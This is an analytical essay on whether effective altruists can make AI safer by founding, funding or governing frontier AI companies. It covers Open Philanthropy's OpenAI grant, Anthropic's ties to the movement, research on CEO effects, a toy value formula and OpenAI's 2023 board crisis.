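# How effective altruists might steer the AI industry by leading its companies

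## Effective altruism, AI companies and the strategy of leading them

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with money and time. Some of its members, and outsiders who share their worries about AI, have tried to make AI safer by founding, governing or running the companies that build it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the fullest attempt so far. An earlier attempt was at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, where a large EA funder obtained a board seat in 2017.

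### From malaria nets to AI

The movement's philosophy grew from an argument that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. Most people agree that we should save a drowning child even if it ruins our clothes. Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so people with money to spare should also give up comforts to save lives abroad. An AFP explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes the organisations that grew from this idea. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income. The pledge at first concerned poverty in developing countries. According to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026), its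 wording changed in 2014 to improving the lives of others, which let members count gifts towards animal welfare or preventing catastrophes.

If distance in space does not matter morally, perhaps distance in time does not either. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, because far more people may live in the future than are alive now. On this view, human extinction would be much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it would also prevent every later generation from existing. Ord's book *The Precipice* argues that people who want to do good should make such risks a top priority, according to Matthews's *This man has donated at least 10% of his salary to charity*. Effective altruists' focus on AI owes much to the rationalists, a neighbouring online community that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Standard notes that Yudkowsky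 was already arguing in the 2000s that an AI far more intelligent than people might kill everyone.

A second argument does not depend on concern for the far future. Coefficient Giving (2025), a grantmaker close to the movement, compares causes by importance, neglectedness (how little money they already attract) and tractability (how much additional money would help). AI safety looks neglected because the leading companies are rewarded quickly for better capabilities (what AI models can do, as distinct from how safe they are), while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall on other people. Companies will therefore tend to spend too little on safety. Anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few decades can accept this reasoning out of concern for people already alive.

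Many effective altruists work on causes other than AI. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety gets the most emphasis, but that global health and development has received much more money for many years. Karnofsky did switch to AI. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview, he called it probably the most important thing to work on, but not by orders of magnitude, because well-meant work on it can so easily do harm.

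### Who has power in a frontier AI company

A frontier AI company develops the most capable AI models of its time. The main examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Few companies do this because the models cost so much to build. When Vox profiled Anthropic in July 2023, the company had raised $1.45 billion and wanted up to $5 billion more over two years. In the same profile, co-founder Jared Kaplan gave the basic safety argument for being at the frontier. He said that safety research is "very, very bottlenecked" by the need to run experiments on frontier models, and almost nobody outside a well-funded company can build one.

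Inside such a company, people who all work on "making AI safe" can have very different amounts of power. A founder who is also chief executive has the most. The Information, a technology news site, described a closed meeting in 2026 at which a director of Anthropic proposed an advertising campaign about AI's benefits, such as drug discovery. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, immediately refused, and the campaign never ran. During the World Cup, Anthropic showed a television advertisement that opened with gloomy images, including a row of gravestones. This account comes from a Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). It suggests that others at Anthropic defer to Amodei, but an advertising campaign is a small matter, and the account doesn't establish whether he could refuse his investors something worth a tenth of the company's revenue.

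Executives who are not founders can move budgets and staff and delay a release, but only while the chief executive backs them. Directors have little part in daily work, but they vote on the largest questions, including who runs the company. Even that vote may not settle the matter. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, and he soon returned to the job.

Ordinary staff decide little outside their own projects, although some of those projects matter a good deal. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith explained in 2025 that he was joining to help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how it should behave. He also expected to disagree with the typical view at the company, because he was more worried than most colleagues about AI systems that pursue goals of their own. An employee who disagrees can argue or leave, and leaving sometimes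 draws more attention. When the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", his post received more than 100 million views, according to The Standard.

### The ties of people and money

Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's largest AI funder, began as a partnership between GiveWell, the movement's best-known charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It started supporting AI safety in 2015 and, according to GiveWell (2017), became independent in June 2017. By the time it renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it had helped Moskovitz and Tuna give away over $4 billion.

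In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee safety and governance work jointly with one other member. *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains the reasoning behind the grant. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It wanted to be closely involved with one of the few organisations that were explicitly working towards transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It reasoned that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk.

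The same document disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted its description. The judgement proved good, but the people who made it, the people it favoured and the man who took the board seat belonged to one small social circle. Later that year, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such disclosures by default. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives the privacy of staff and grantees as one reason, and adds that those who approve grants still take relationships into account.

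In 2021 the Amodeis and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Anthropic (2021) announced a first large funding round of $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk, led the round, and Moskovitz took part. According to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Sam Bankman-Fried led the next round, of $580 million. He was then the movement's most famous donor, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. By 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board, and Robinson was among the first trustees of the trust that would later elect most of the board.

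Karnofsky, who had married Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic in 2025. He works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. The policy is Anthropic's published safety framework, which sets out the safeguards that must be in place before the company trains or releases more capable models.

Some AI company staff also have ties to effective altruism. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that came out of the movement, has used its podcast and job board to direct people towards AI safety work, including jobs at AI companies. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. Infobae reports that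 the Wall Street Journal counted at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees among the signatories of the 10% pledge. Dario Amodei signed it in 2010.

Money may soon flow from Anthropic's founders to charities. The seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* valued at $112 billion when the company went public in November 2026. Charities that depend on those gifts would have a reason to be less critical of the company.

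These facts establish a shared origin and a habit of hiring from the same pool, but not that anyone in the movement directs Anthropic. EA has no leader who could do so, and some of Anthropic's harshest critics are also effective altruists.

### Why the label is the wrong test

Amodei says he is not an effective altruist, and his sister also rejects the term. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a memo by a political adviser to President Trump circulated in the White House in September 2026 and named both siblings among the people who built the EA network. The memo overstates their role, since Ord, MacAskill, Karnofsky and Hassenfeld were the founders and Amodei was an early donor. But it gives Amodei, a chief executive who needs the government's goodwill, a strong reason to avoid the label.

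For this strategy, an aligned leader is a founder, executive or director who takes the post mainly to reduce AI's risks to humanity, whether or not they call themselves an effective altruist. Going by the label would include Bankman-Fried but exclude Amodei and Elon Musk, who helped create OpenAI in 2015 to guard against the threat he saw in AI.

A drawback of the wider definition is that it depends on motive, which outsiders can only infer from conduct. A promise to give away a fortune is decent evidence of generosity, but much weaker evidence of how someone will run the company that produces the fortune.

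### The strategy as a chain

A theory of change describes the steps by which someone expects an action to produce a result. Open Philanthropy's reasoning in 2017 and Karnofsky's later defence of working at Anthropic together suggest one with five steps.

1. An aligned person gains power in a frontier company. This fails if the person turns out to want something else, or receives a title with little authority behind it.
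2. The company stays competitive. It may run short of money, chips or talent, or it may keep up only by dropping the precautions that made it worth having.
3. The leader has real discretion. Investors, customers, a government or the pace of rivals may rule out every choice that costs much.
4. Rivals or governments change what they do as a result. They may ignore the example, or see one more competitor and speed up.
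5. The leader's goals survive. Wealth, status and loyalty to colleagues can alter what people want without their noticing.

The fourth link matters more than admirers of any particular leader tend to assume, because one careful company does not make the world safe if four careless ones are equally advanced. Karnofsky, a senior figure at Anthropic, described three ways a company's influence can spread. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for others to copy. It can attract recruits by behaving responsibly and so push competitors to improve, which people in the field call a race to the top. And it can use its access to powerful models to tell the world what they can do. He also told 80,000 Hours that he saw no way to reach a really low level of risk unless government policy played an important part, so by his account even a perfectly run Anthropic would not be enough.

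The plan works only if every link holds, so their probabilities multiply. If each of the five links has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have held, the whole chain has about a 33% chance (0.8 to the fifth power). At 90% per link, the chance is 59%. These numbers are invented, and a link can hold partially, as when a leader has some discretion or rivals copy a few measures. Still, the arithmetic gives some reason to doubt that a trustworthy person at the top is most of what the plan needs.

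The harm also depends on which link fails. If an aligned person never gains power, the world has lost one career's worth of effort, but if the company becomes a leader and a later link fails, the world has another powerful AI developer and little benefit from it. The links are also not independent, because the billions that keep a company competitive come from people who expect something in return, which weakens the third link and perhaps the fifth.

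### The other routes

Someone with the same worries could instead earn to give, which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. Far more people can do this than can lead an AI company, and donors can switch to another project when one disappoints. Karnofsky thought in 2025 that the case for donating to AI safety was getting stronger, partly because it is awkward for one or a few very large funders to pay for everything. But donating gives no say over what a company trains or releases. Unusually, founders with shares to give away can both donate and lead a company.

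Outside advocates can ask for things that a company is unlikely to ask of itself. The main one is capability restraint, which means deliberately slowing, limiting or halting the development of more capable AI. Carlsmith accepts that restraint is extremely important and that AI companies have strong incentives to resist it. But he doubts that outsiders are always better placed to bring it about, because a company can credibly share evidence of danger and support regulation. Outsiders keep their independence but see less of what happens inside the companies.

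Government work can influence the one institution able to bind every company at once, including those whose leaders do not believe in the risks. Its weakness is that officials change. Karnofsky warned that a person who helps to create a new power over AI cannot know who will later hold it or what they will want.

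## How much difference one leader can make

Each large AI company will have a chief executive whether or not an effective altruist takes the job. A leader's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens and what would have happened without them, so it depends on who would otherwise hold the post. If a chief executive delays a new model by three months to finish testing it, and the likeliest alternative would have delayed it by two, the leader has added one month. Because of this problem, known as replaceability, some leaders with impressive records make very little difference. A leader who does only moderately well may still make a large difference by keeping out someone reckless.

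A founder's effect is harder to judge because the company might not have existed without them. Its staff, money and chips would then have gone elsewhere, some to rivals, and people who follow the industry disagree about what those rivals would have done with them.

Applicants can also use replaceability to excuse taking a job that does some harm, arguing that hundreds of other people want it and the harm will happen anyway. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) treats this as a fairly weak argument. An employer who offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, so if the work is harmful, the company will do more of it. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that AI companies are short of talent, in which case an extra recruit adds to their workforce instead of replacing another candidate.

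A board normally picks the chief executive it thinks will make the company most successful. A leader aligned with effective altruism who gets the job will therefore probably bring more caution than the other candidates would have, but also faster growth and more capable models, and the growth may be harmful.

### What research on ordinary companies has found

Economists and management scholars have tried for decades to measure how much companies change with their leaders. Their data cover profits and spending, not AI safety, but the best-known studies compare different leaders of the same firm, which is roughly the comparison needed to assess how replaceable a leader is.

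Bertrand and Schoar's *Managing with Style* (2003) followed just over 500 senior managers who had spent at least three years at each of two or more large American firms. These moves help separate a manager's influence from the character of the firm, which is impossible when a manager never moves. If a firm starts buying other companies when a manager arrives, and that manager's previous firm did the same, the manager begins to look like the cause.

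The two economists first predicted the decisions of about 600 firms from each firm's long-run habits, the year and changing circumstances such as cash flow. They then added the managers' identities and checked how much the predictions improved. The share of variation explained, adjusted for the number of variables in the model, rose by more than four percentage points on average, including five points for research and development spending and about 11 for the number of acquisitions. A manager in the top quarter also raised a firm's return on assets (its yearly profit as a share of everything it owns) by about three points, and one in the bottom quarter lowered it by about as much.

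Bertrand and Schoar checked whether boards were just hiring managers whose reputations suited changes already under way. They pretended that each manager had joined the second firm three years early, and the link almost vanished. They still did not claim to have measured cause and effect, because firms do not choose managers at random. A board that wants acquisitions may look for an acquisitive manager, and if that person declines, it can hire another. In that case, managers would have real styles but still be easy to replace. Investors who want an AI company to grow fast could look for a chief executive in the same way.

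The original result has not held up well. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial “style”*, repeated the analysis and mostly found weaker effects. They then assigned managers at random to firms where they had never worked. These invented careers explained the firms' decisions about as well as the real ones did. Much of the apparent influence may therefore come from the statistical method.

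There is a similar dispute over the "CEO effect", the share of the variation in firms' profits associated with changes of chief executive, after accounting for the year, the industry and the firm. Estimates are usually near 15%. Fitza (2014) objected in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* that the usual method counts luck as part of the effect. Using the 1,500 largest American firms from 1993 to 2012, he measured an effect of 17.7%. When he replaced the profits with random numbers, which no chief executive could have influenced, the method still produced an average effect of 13.3%.

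The average of a few random numbers rarely equals the overall average, so across thousands of short tenures, the method counts chance differences as the work of individuals. Carrier Management (2015), an insurance trade publication, reported Fitza's point that the average chief executive lasts only four years, which may be too short for good and bad luck to cancel out. Fitza estimated the part of the effect that researchers could clearly distinguish from chance at 3.9% to 5.0%.

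In *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, Quigley and Graffin (2017) replied that better statistics remove the problem. They reproduced Fitza's results, corrected them for the number of variables, and then used a multilevel model, which groups each chief executive's years within a firm and each firm within an industry.

| Analysis | CEO effect in real data | CEO effect in random data |
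|---|---|---|
| Fitza, usual method | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, usual method | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| The same, corrected for number of variables | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Quigley and Graffin admitted that one kind of luck remains in their estimate. A chief executive may inherit a successful product or, as Mary Barra did at General Motors, a recall of faulty ignition switches, and the consequences can last for much of a tenure. They expected such luck to hide distinctive leadership about as often as it is mistaken for it. That seems too generous, because luck unrelated to skill widens the overall spread of results, which is what the CEO effect measures, even though it hides some individuals' talent. Their 21.8% therefore looks more like an upper limit for the firms they studied than a best estimate. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs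 really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck, whatever the method.

Illness offers a cleaner test, because a firm's strategy rarely puts its chief executive in hospital. Bennedsen, Pérez‐González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, used hospital stays to measure the effect of a chief executive's sudden absence. The data covered nearly 13,000 small and medium-sized Danish firms between 1996 and 2012, according to INSEAD, the business school where Bennedsen teaches. *Do CEOs Matter?* reports that a ten-day stay cut operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average. The effect was larger in growing firms and in industries that depend on skilled people, and both conditions apply to frontier AI companies. Hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar effect.

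This is good evidence that chief executives do something useful. But it measures what companies lose when the chief executive is absent, while replaceability depends on how much results would differ under another chief executive.

Wanting the job may not be a good sign either. *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment that randomly assigned managers to several teams. Managers had a large effect on how well teams did, but people who wanted to be in charge performed worse than people picked at random. Running a laboratory team is very different from running Anthropic, and the experiment measured competence rather than values. Still, the result is a small warning to effective altruists who seek power because they expect to use it well.

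This evidence gives some reason to believe that leaders matter, but very little basis for estimating how much. The studies may also underestimate the effect of founders. Quigley and Graffin left out every firm that had only one chief executive throughout the period, because they could not have separated that person's effect from the firm's. Anthropic, which Dario Amodei has led since its founding, would be excluded from such a dataset. A founder picks the first staff, the legal form and many of the habits that researchers would later credit to the company itself.

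Profit is also a poor guide to conduct. Two chief executives could earn identical returns while taking very different risks with the public's safety.

### How much freedom an AI chief executive has

In 1987 the management scholars Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein proposed a way to reconcile the view that leaders are decisive with the view that they are nearly irrelevant. They argued that a leader's influence depends on managerial discretion, or latitude of action, which varies with conditions outside the firm, the firm itself and the leader's own psychology. They added that discretion "allows change and variations but does not ensure it", since a manager with many options may still choose to carry on as before.

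A CEO seems to make more difference in a private company than in a public one. Quigley, Chirico and Baù (2021), in *Does the CEO effect on performance differ in private versus public firms?*, compared large Swedish companies and found a CEO effect of 23.8% in privately held firms and 16.6% in listed ones. When they matched firms by industry, size and profitability, the effects were 27.6% and 16.4%. Private companies face less regulation and no quarterly pressure from the stock market, which may give their leaders more room to do unusual things, whether good or bad.

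The Swedish figures are only weak evidence that a chief executive such as Amodei would lose some discretion if the company listed its shares. They come from different firms rather than from the same firms before and after listing, and Fitza's objection about luck applies to them too. Private ownership can also restrict a leader if a few owners hold most of the shares. Working in the United States, however, may give a leader more discretion. Earlier research that Quigley and colleagues cite found that chief executives had more discretion there than in any of the 14 other countries it covered.

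The people who finance and supply a frontier AI company have unusual leverage over it. A private AI company has to raise money repeatedly, so its chief executive must satisfy future investors as well as current ones. Once the company is listed, shareholders can sell, and a falling share price makes it harder to keep staff who are paid partly in shares. A company that rents the computers it uses to train its models cannot easily defy the cloud supplier that owns them. A supplier that has also invested in the company or sells the company's models can apply pressure in other ways too.

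Staff can be as powerful as a company's leaders. After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, employees threatened to leave, and Altman seemed willing to take them to Microsoft, the company's partner. He got his job back, and most of the directors lost their seats. This shows what a leader can do with the staff's support, but it doesn't prove that an AI chief executive has enormous discretion. Employees who own shares might not as readily support a chief executive who wanted to stop training new models for a year. Staff may be more willing to do so at a company that has recruited many people worried about AI, and they could also punish a leader who dropped precautions.

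Competition may also limit how much difference one leader can make. 80,000 Hours observes that all the leading companies face the same commercial pressure to build more powerful AI quickly, and expects this to make them behave more alike. An aligned leader would then have fewer decisions to make, and would make the remaining ones less differently from a replacement.

A leader's freedom therefore depends greatly on the decision. A chief executive can probably publish safety research, admit to a failed test or support a modest law without asking anyone's permission. Dividing computing power between teams is a bigger sacrifice but still largely an internal matter. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems far more capable than people. Several senior members left in spring 2024, complaining of a lack of support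 and reportedly of never getting access to that share, and the company dissolved the team. It is hard to blame investors or rivals alone for that outcome. Leaders probably have the least freedom to halt training for a long time, since the company might not survive it. Unfortunately, that is the decision that matters most to people who think capability restraint is necessary.

### A formula for a leader's value

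A simple formula brings these considerations together:

**V = q × d × (a − r) × s − c**

V is the net good that comes from an aligned leader holding the post.

- q is the chance that the leader's goals survive.
- d is the share of the company's decisions that the leader controls.
- a is how good those decisions would be if an aligned leader made them, and r is how good they would be under the likeliest replacement. The difference, a − r, is where replaceability enters.
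- s is the spread to other firms. It equals 1 if nobody else changes and exceeds 1 if rivals copy the company's precautions.
- c is the harm from added competition, such as rivals speeding up because they face one more strong competitor.

The following numbers are invented and have arbitrary units. Let the leader control 30% of decisions (d = 0.3), let the gap from a replacement be 10, let imitation by rivals add half as much again (s = 1.5), and let the harm from competition be 2. If the leader's goals have a 60% chance of surviving:

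V = 0.6 × 0.3 × 10 × 1.5 − 2 = 2.7 − 2 = **+0.7**

If the chance is 40%:

V = 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 × 1.5 − 2 = 1.8 − 2 = **−0.2**

The appointment breaks even when the leader has about a 44% chance of keeping their goals (q). No interviewer or funder could reliably tell a 60% chance from a 40% chance, yet that difference decides whether the appointment does good or harm. The result is just as sensitive to the other terms. With q back at 0.6, V falls to −0.2 if the leader controls 20% of decisions instead of 30%, or if rivals copy nothing (s = 1).

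Taking over an existing company also looks like a better bet than founding one under this formula, because the company already competes at the frontier and the new leader adds less competition. If c were 0.5 instead of 2, V would be positive whenever q exceeded about 11%. But few effective altruists will ever be offered the chance to run an existing company, and a newcomer appointed by the board probably controls fewer decisions than a founder does.

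The formula's largest omission is the harm that a leader may do after drifting. As written, a leader whose goals do not survive is worth exactly as much as the replacement. They could easily be worse, because they know how to talk about safety and the people best placed to object may trust them as old friends. Adding the term −(1 − q) × d × h × s would account for this, where h is how much worse than the replacement a drifted leader would be. With h = 5, also an invented figure, the result for q = 0.6 falls by 0.9, from +0.7 to −0.2, and the break-even value of q rises from 44% to 63%.

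The formula also ignores what the person could have achieved elsewhere, for instance in government. It treats all decisions as equally important, although a leader may control a third of them and none of the most important ones. Its terms depend on one another, since rivals are most likely to copy a company that is beating them, and such a company also adds most to the competition. V is an average, so it can be positive even when there is a small chance of disaster that many people would refuse to accept on everyone else's behalf.

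### Why advice for employees does not settle the matter for leaders

80,000 Hours has published the most detailed guidance, written mainly for employees, on whether people worried about AI should join these companies. Its overall recommendation has always been "it's complicated", but its tone has changed.

In the June 2023 version, 80,000 Hours thought that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety", and that any or all of them might be striking the right balance between success and caution. It listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance, security and standards as one advantage of working there. It thought that advancing capabilities was probably harmful overall, but that many capabilities roles, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do some good.

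In the latest version, substantially updated in August 2024, 80,000 Hours is warier. It now says that "some" roles, rather than many, have high potential to reduce risks. It warns that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies probably speed up the arrival of very powerful AI, and advises against taking them unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leadership. It now treats influencing a company's culture as a possible bonus that "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join. It is particularly worried about OpenAI, citing the events of 2023, the loss of the superalignment team and agreements that had stopped departing staff from criticising the company. It advises readers to look for costly evidence of good intentions, such as large expenditures, rather than rely on what companies and their employees say.

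This shift looks like a reasonable response to events, though 80,000 Hours discloses a connection to Anthropic through Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of 80,000 Hours.

80,000 Hours has become more cautious about the companies but no less interested in AI. In 2025 it decided to concentrate on helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which it thought companies might plausibly develop by 2030. It went further in July 2026, announcing in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* that the board would no longer list mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare or climate change.

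80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* also urges people already inside AI companies to use their position, because they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It gives the example of OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. Its other two examples are people who left. Jade Leung is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project. So a job at an AI company can be a good place to learn before doing something more useful elsewhere.

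Little of this applies directly to a chief executive. An employee can choose a job that reduces risk even at a careless company, such as protecting models from theft. A chief executive is responsible for everything the company does, including fundraising, sales and training more capable models, the kinds of work 80,000 Hours tells most people to avoid. Its exception for companies with trustworthy leadership doesn't help much, because chief executives would be judging their own trustworthiness.

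A founder also affects the AI race far more than a single researcher does. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours argued that one more researcher barely affects the pace of AI. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so an extra person would add about 1/6,000 to the effort while learning things that could help safety later. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people can use it to justify unethical acts, and the adviser said it does not apply to major companies or funders. Someone who founds one of a handful of frontier companies has added far more than 1/6,000 to the competition. But a founder also has a larger chance to do good, since 80,000 Hours said in 2023 that staff would probably not influence many specific decisions unless they were very senior.

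Resigning is also harder for a leader to justify than for an employee. 80,000 Hours advises employees to keep enough savings, and enough friends outside the company, to be able to quit if the work turns out to be harmful. The company loses some labour and perhaps some reputation when a researcher quits, but when a chief executive resigns on principle, the job goes to the person they took it to keep out. An aligned leader will therefore always have a respectable reason to stay. A leader whose goals have changed may see no reason to leave, so someone else needs the power to remove them.

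## Board seats, trusts and voting shares

People who worry about AI have tried to hold companies to their purpose by taking board seats, putting a non-profit in charge, setting up an independent trust and issuing shares with extra votes. Such formal control can fail even when the law is clear, as OpenAI's board found in 2023.

### What $30 million bought at OpenAI

Open Philanthropy published its reasoning for the 2017 grant to OpenAI largely because of the grant's size and unusual form. OpenAI's staff reviewed the text before publication, so it was unlikely to include frank doubts about OpenAI.

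The board seat that came with the grant gave Holden Karnofsky one vote. After Elon Musk left in early 2018, OpenAI listed four board members: Karnofsky and the co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The three co-founders could outvote him whenever they agreed, so he had to rely on persuasion.

It is hard to say what Karnofsky achieved as a director. In an EA Forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one commenter said that he made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but warned that it is difficult to establish what any single director changes. During his time on the board, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, and the future founders of Anthropic left. He may have softened some of these events or had no effect on them.

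Hoffman (2017) criticized the grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counting it as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that the money was nominal to OpenAI and that its real gain was a public endorsement from a respected safety funder. The EA Forum discussion partly supports him, since it describes Altman as inviting Open Philanthropy to join rather than selling a seat to raise cash. But the money was hardly nominal, since OpenAI later put its non-profit's total donations at roughly $135 million, which would make the grant more than a fifth of them.

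The seat's most important effect may have been indirect. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined later that year and voted to dismiss Altman in 2023.

### DeepMind's founders ask for independence

DeepMind's founders tried to win control after they had sold their company. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, similar to a non-profit's, because they thought no single corporation should control very powerful AI. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks without agreeing to this.

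DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with, because Google owned the company and covered its losses of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. They could have threatened to resign, but Google would have kept the models, the computers and probably much of the staff. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. Founders who want legal guarantees should probably demand them before they sell, while the buyer still needs their signatures.

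### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's structure looked much stronger. A non-profit controlled the business, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Altman had helped design this arrangement, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI, and the outside directors were Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

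On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board, but gave almost no detail. Brockman resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only minutes before the public.

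Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. On Sunday night the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying that they might follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. OpenAI and Anthropic also discussed a merger that would have put the Amodeis in charge of both companies. Accounts differ on which side raised the idea, and the merger did not happen.

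Late on Tuesday the two sides reached an agreement. Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. As concessions to the departing directors, Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

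### Why legal power was not enough

The directors had the right to choose who ran OpenAI, but they could not make anyone work for that person.

Staff had a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors were preparing to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put that sale at risk. The 700 people who signed probably had other motives too. Many admired Altman and could see their colleagues signing, and the board had given them neither a good explanation for his removal nor any other reason to accept it.

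Microsoft made the threat credible because it supplied the computers OpenAI depended on and already had rights to use much of OpenAI's technology. Its offer also meant that employees would not have to find new jobs individually. If the directors had held out, they might have kept full legal control of OpenAI but lost most of its staff and angered Microsoft.

The board might have won if it had told Microsoft earlier, lined up a permanent successor or published its evidence on the first day. Toner later said that the directors acted in secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he had any warning. They may have been right about Altman, but the secrecy left nobody outside the boardroom ready to defend the decision.

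### What each side said afterwards

Toner gave her fullest account in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and in some cases lied to it. She said the directors learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman did not tell them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund and gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that he had tried to push her off the board after she published a paper he disliked. In a joint article in The Economist that month, Toner and McCauley concluded that companies cannot reliably govern themselves under pressure to make a profit. Sutskever later testified, in a lawsuit brought by Musk, that he had written a long memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

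Altman said he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection. In a January 2025 essay he called the episode a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, including himself. The law firm that investigated for the new board found that trust between Altman and the old directors had broken down. It also found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The new board restored him to his board seat in March 2024. The review is weaker evidence than a court's judgement would be, because OpenAI published only a summary of the findings and the board that commissioned the review existed because of Altman's return.

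On either account, the dispute was about honesty, so it was not a clean test of whether a board can stop a company from doing something dangerous. That should worry anyone who relies on boards, because staff can understand a charge of lying to directors fairly easily, and a board that wanted to halt training over a risk many employees doubted would have a harder case to make.

TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* noted that some of the directors who removed Altman had ties to effective altruism. Jaan Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first large funding round, told Semafor that the crisis had exposed the fragility of "voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and the world should not count on them to work as intended. Tallinn had good reason to hope such schemes would succeed, which makes his verdict more persuasive.

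### What OpenAI's non-profit kept

At the end of 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its non-profit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there. In October 2025 it completed the restructuring, which turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose.

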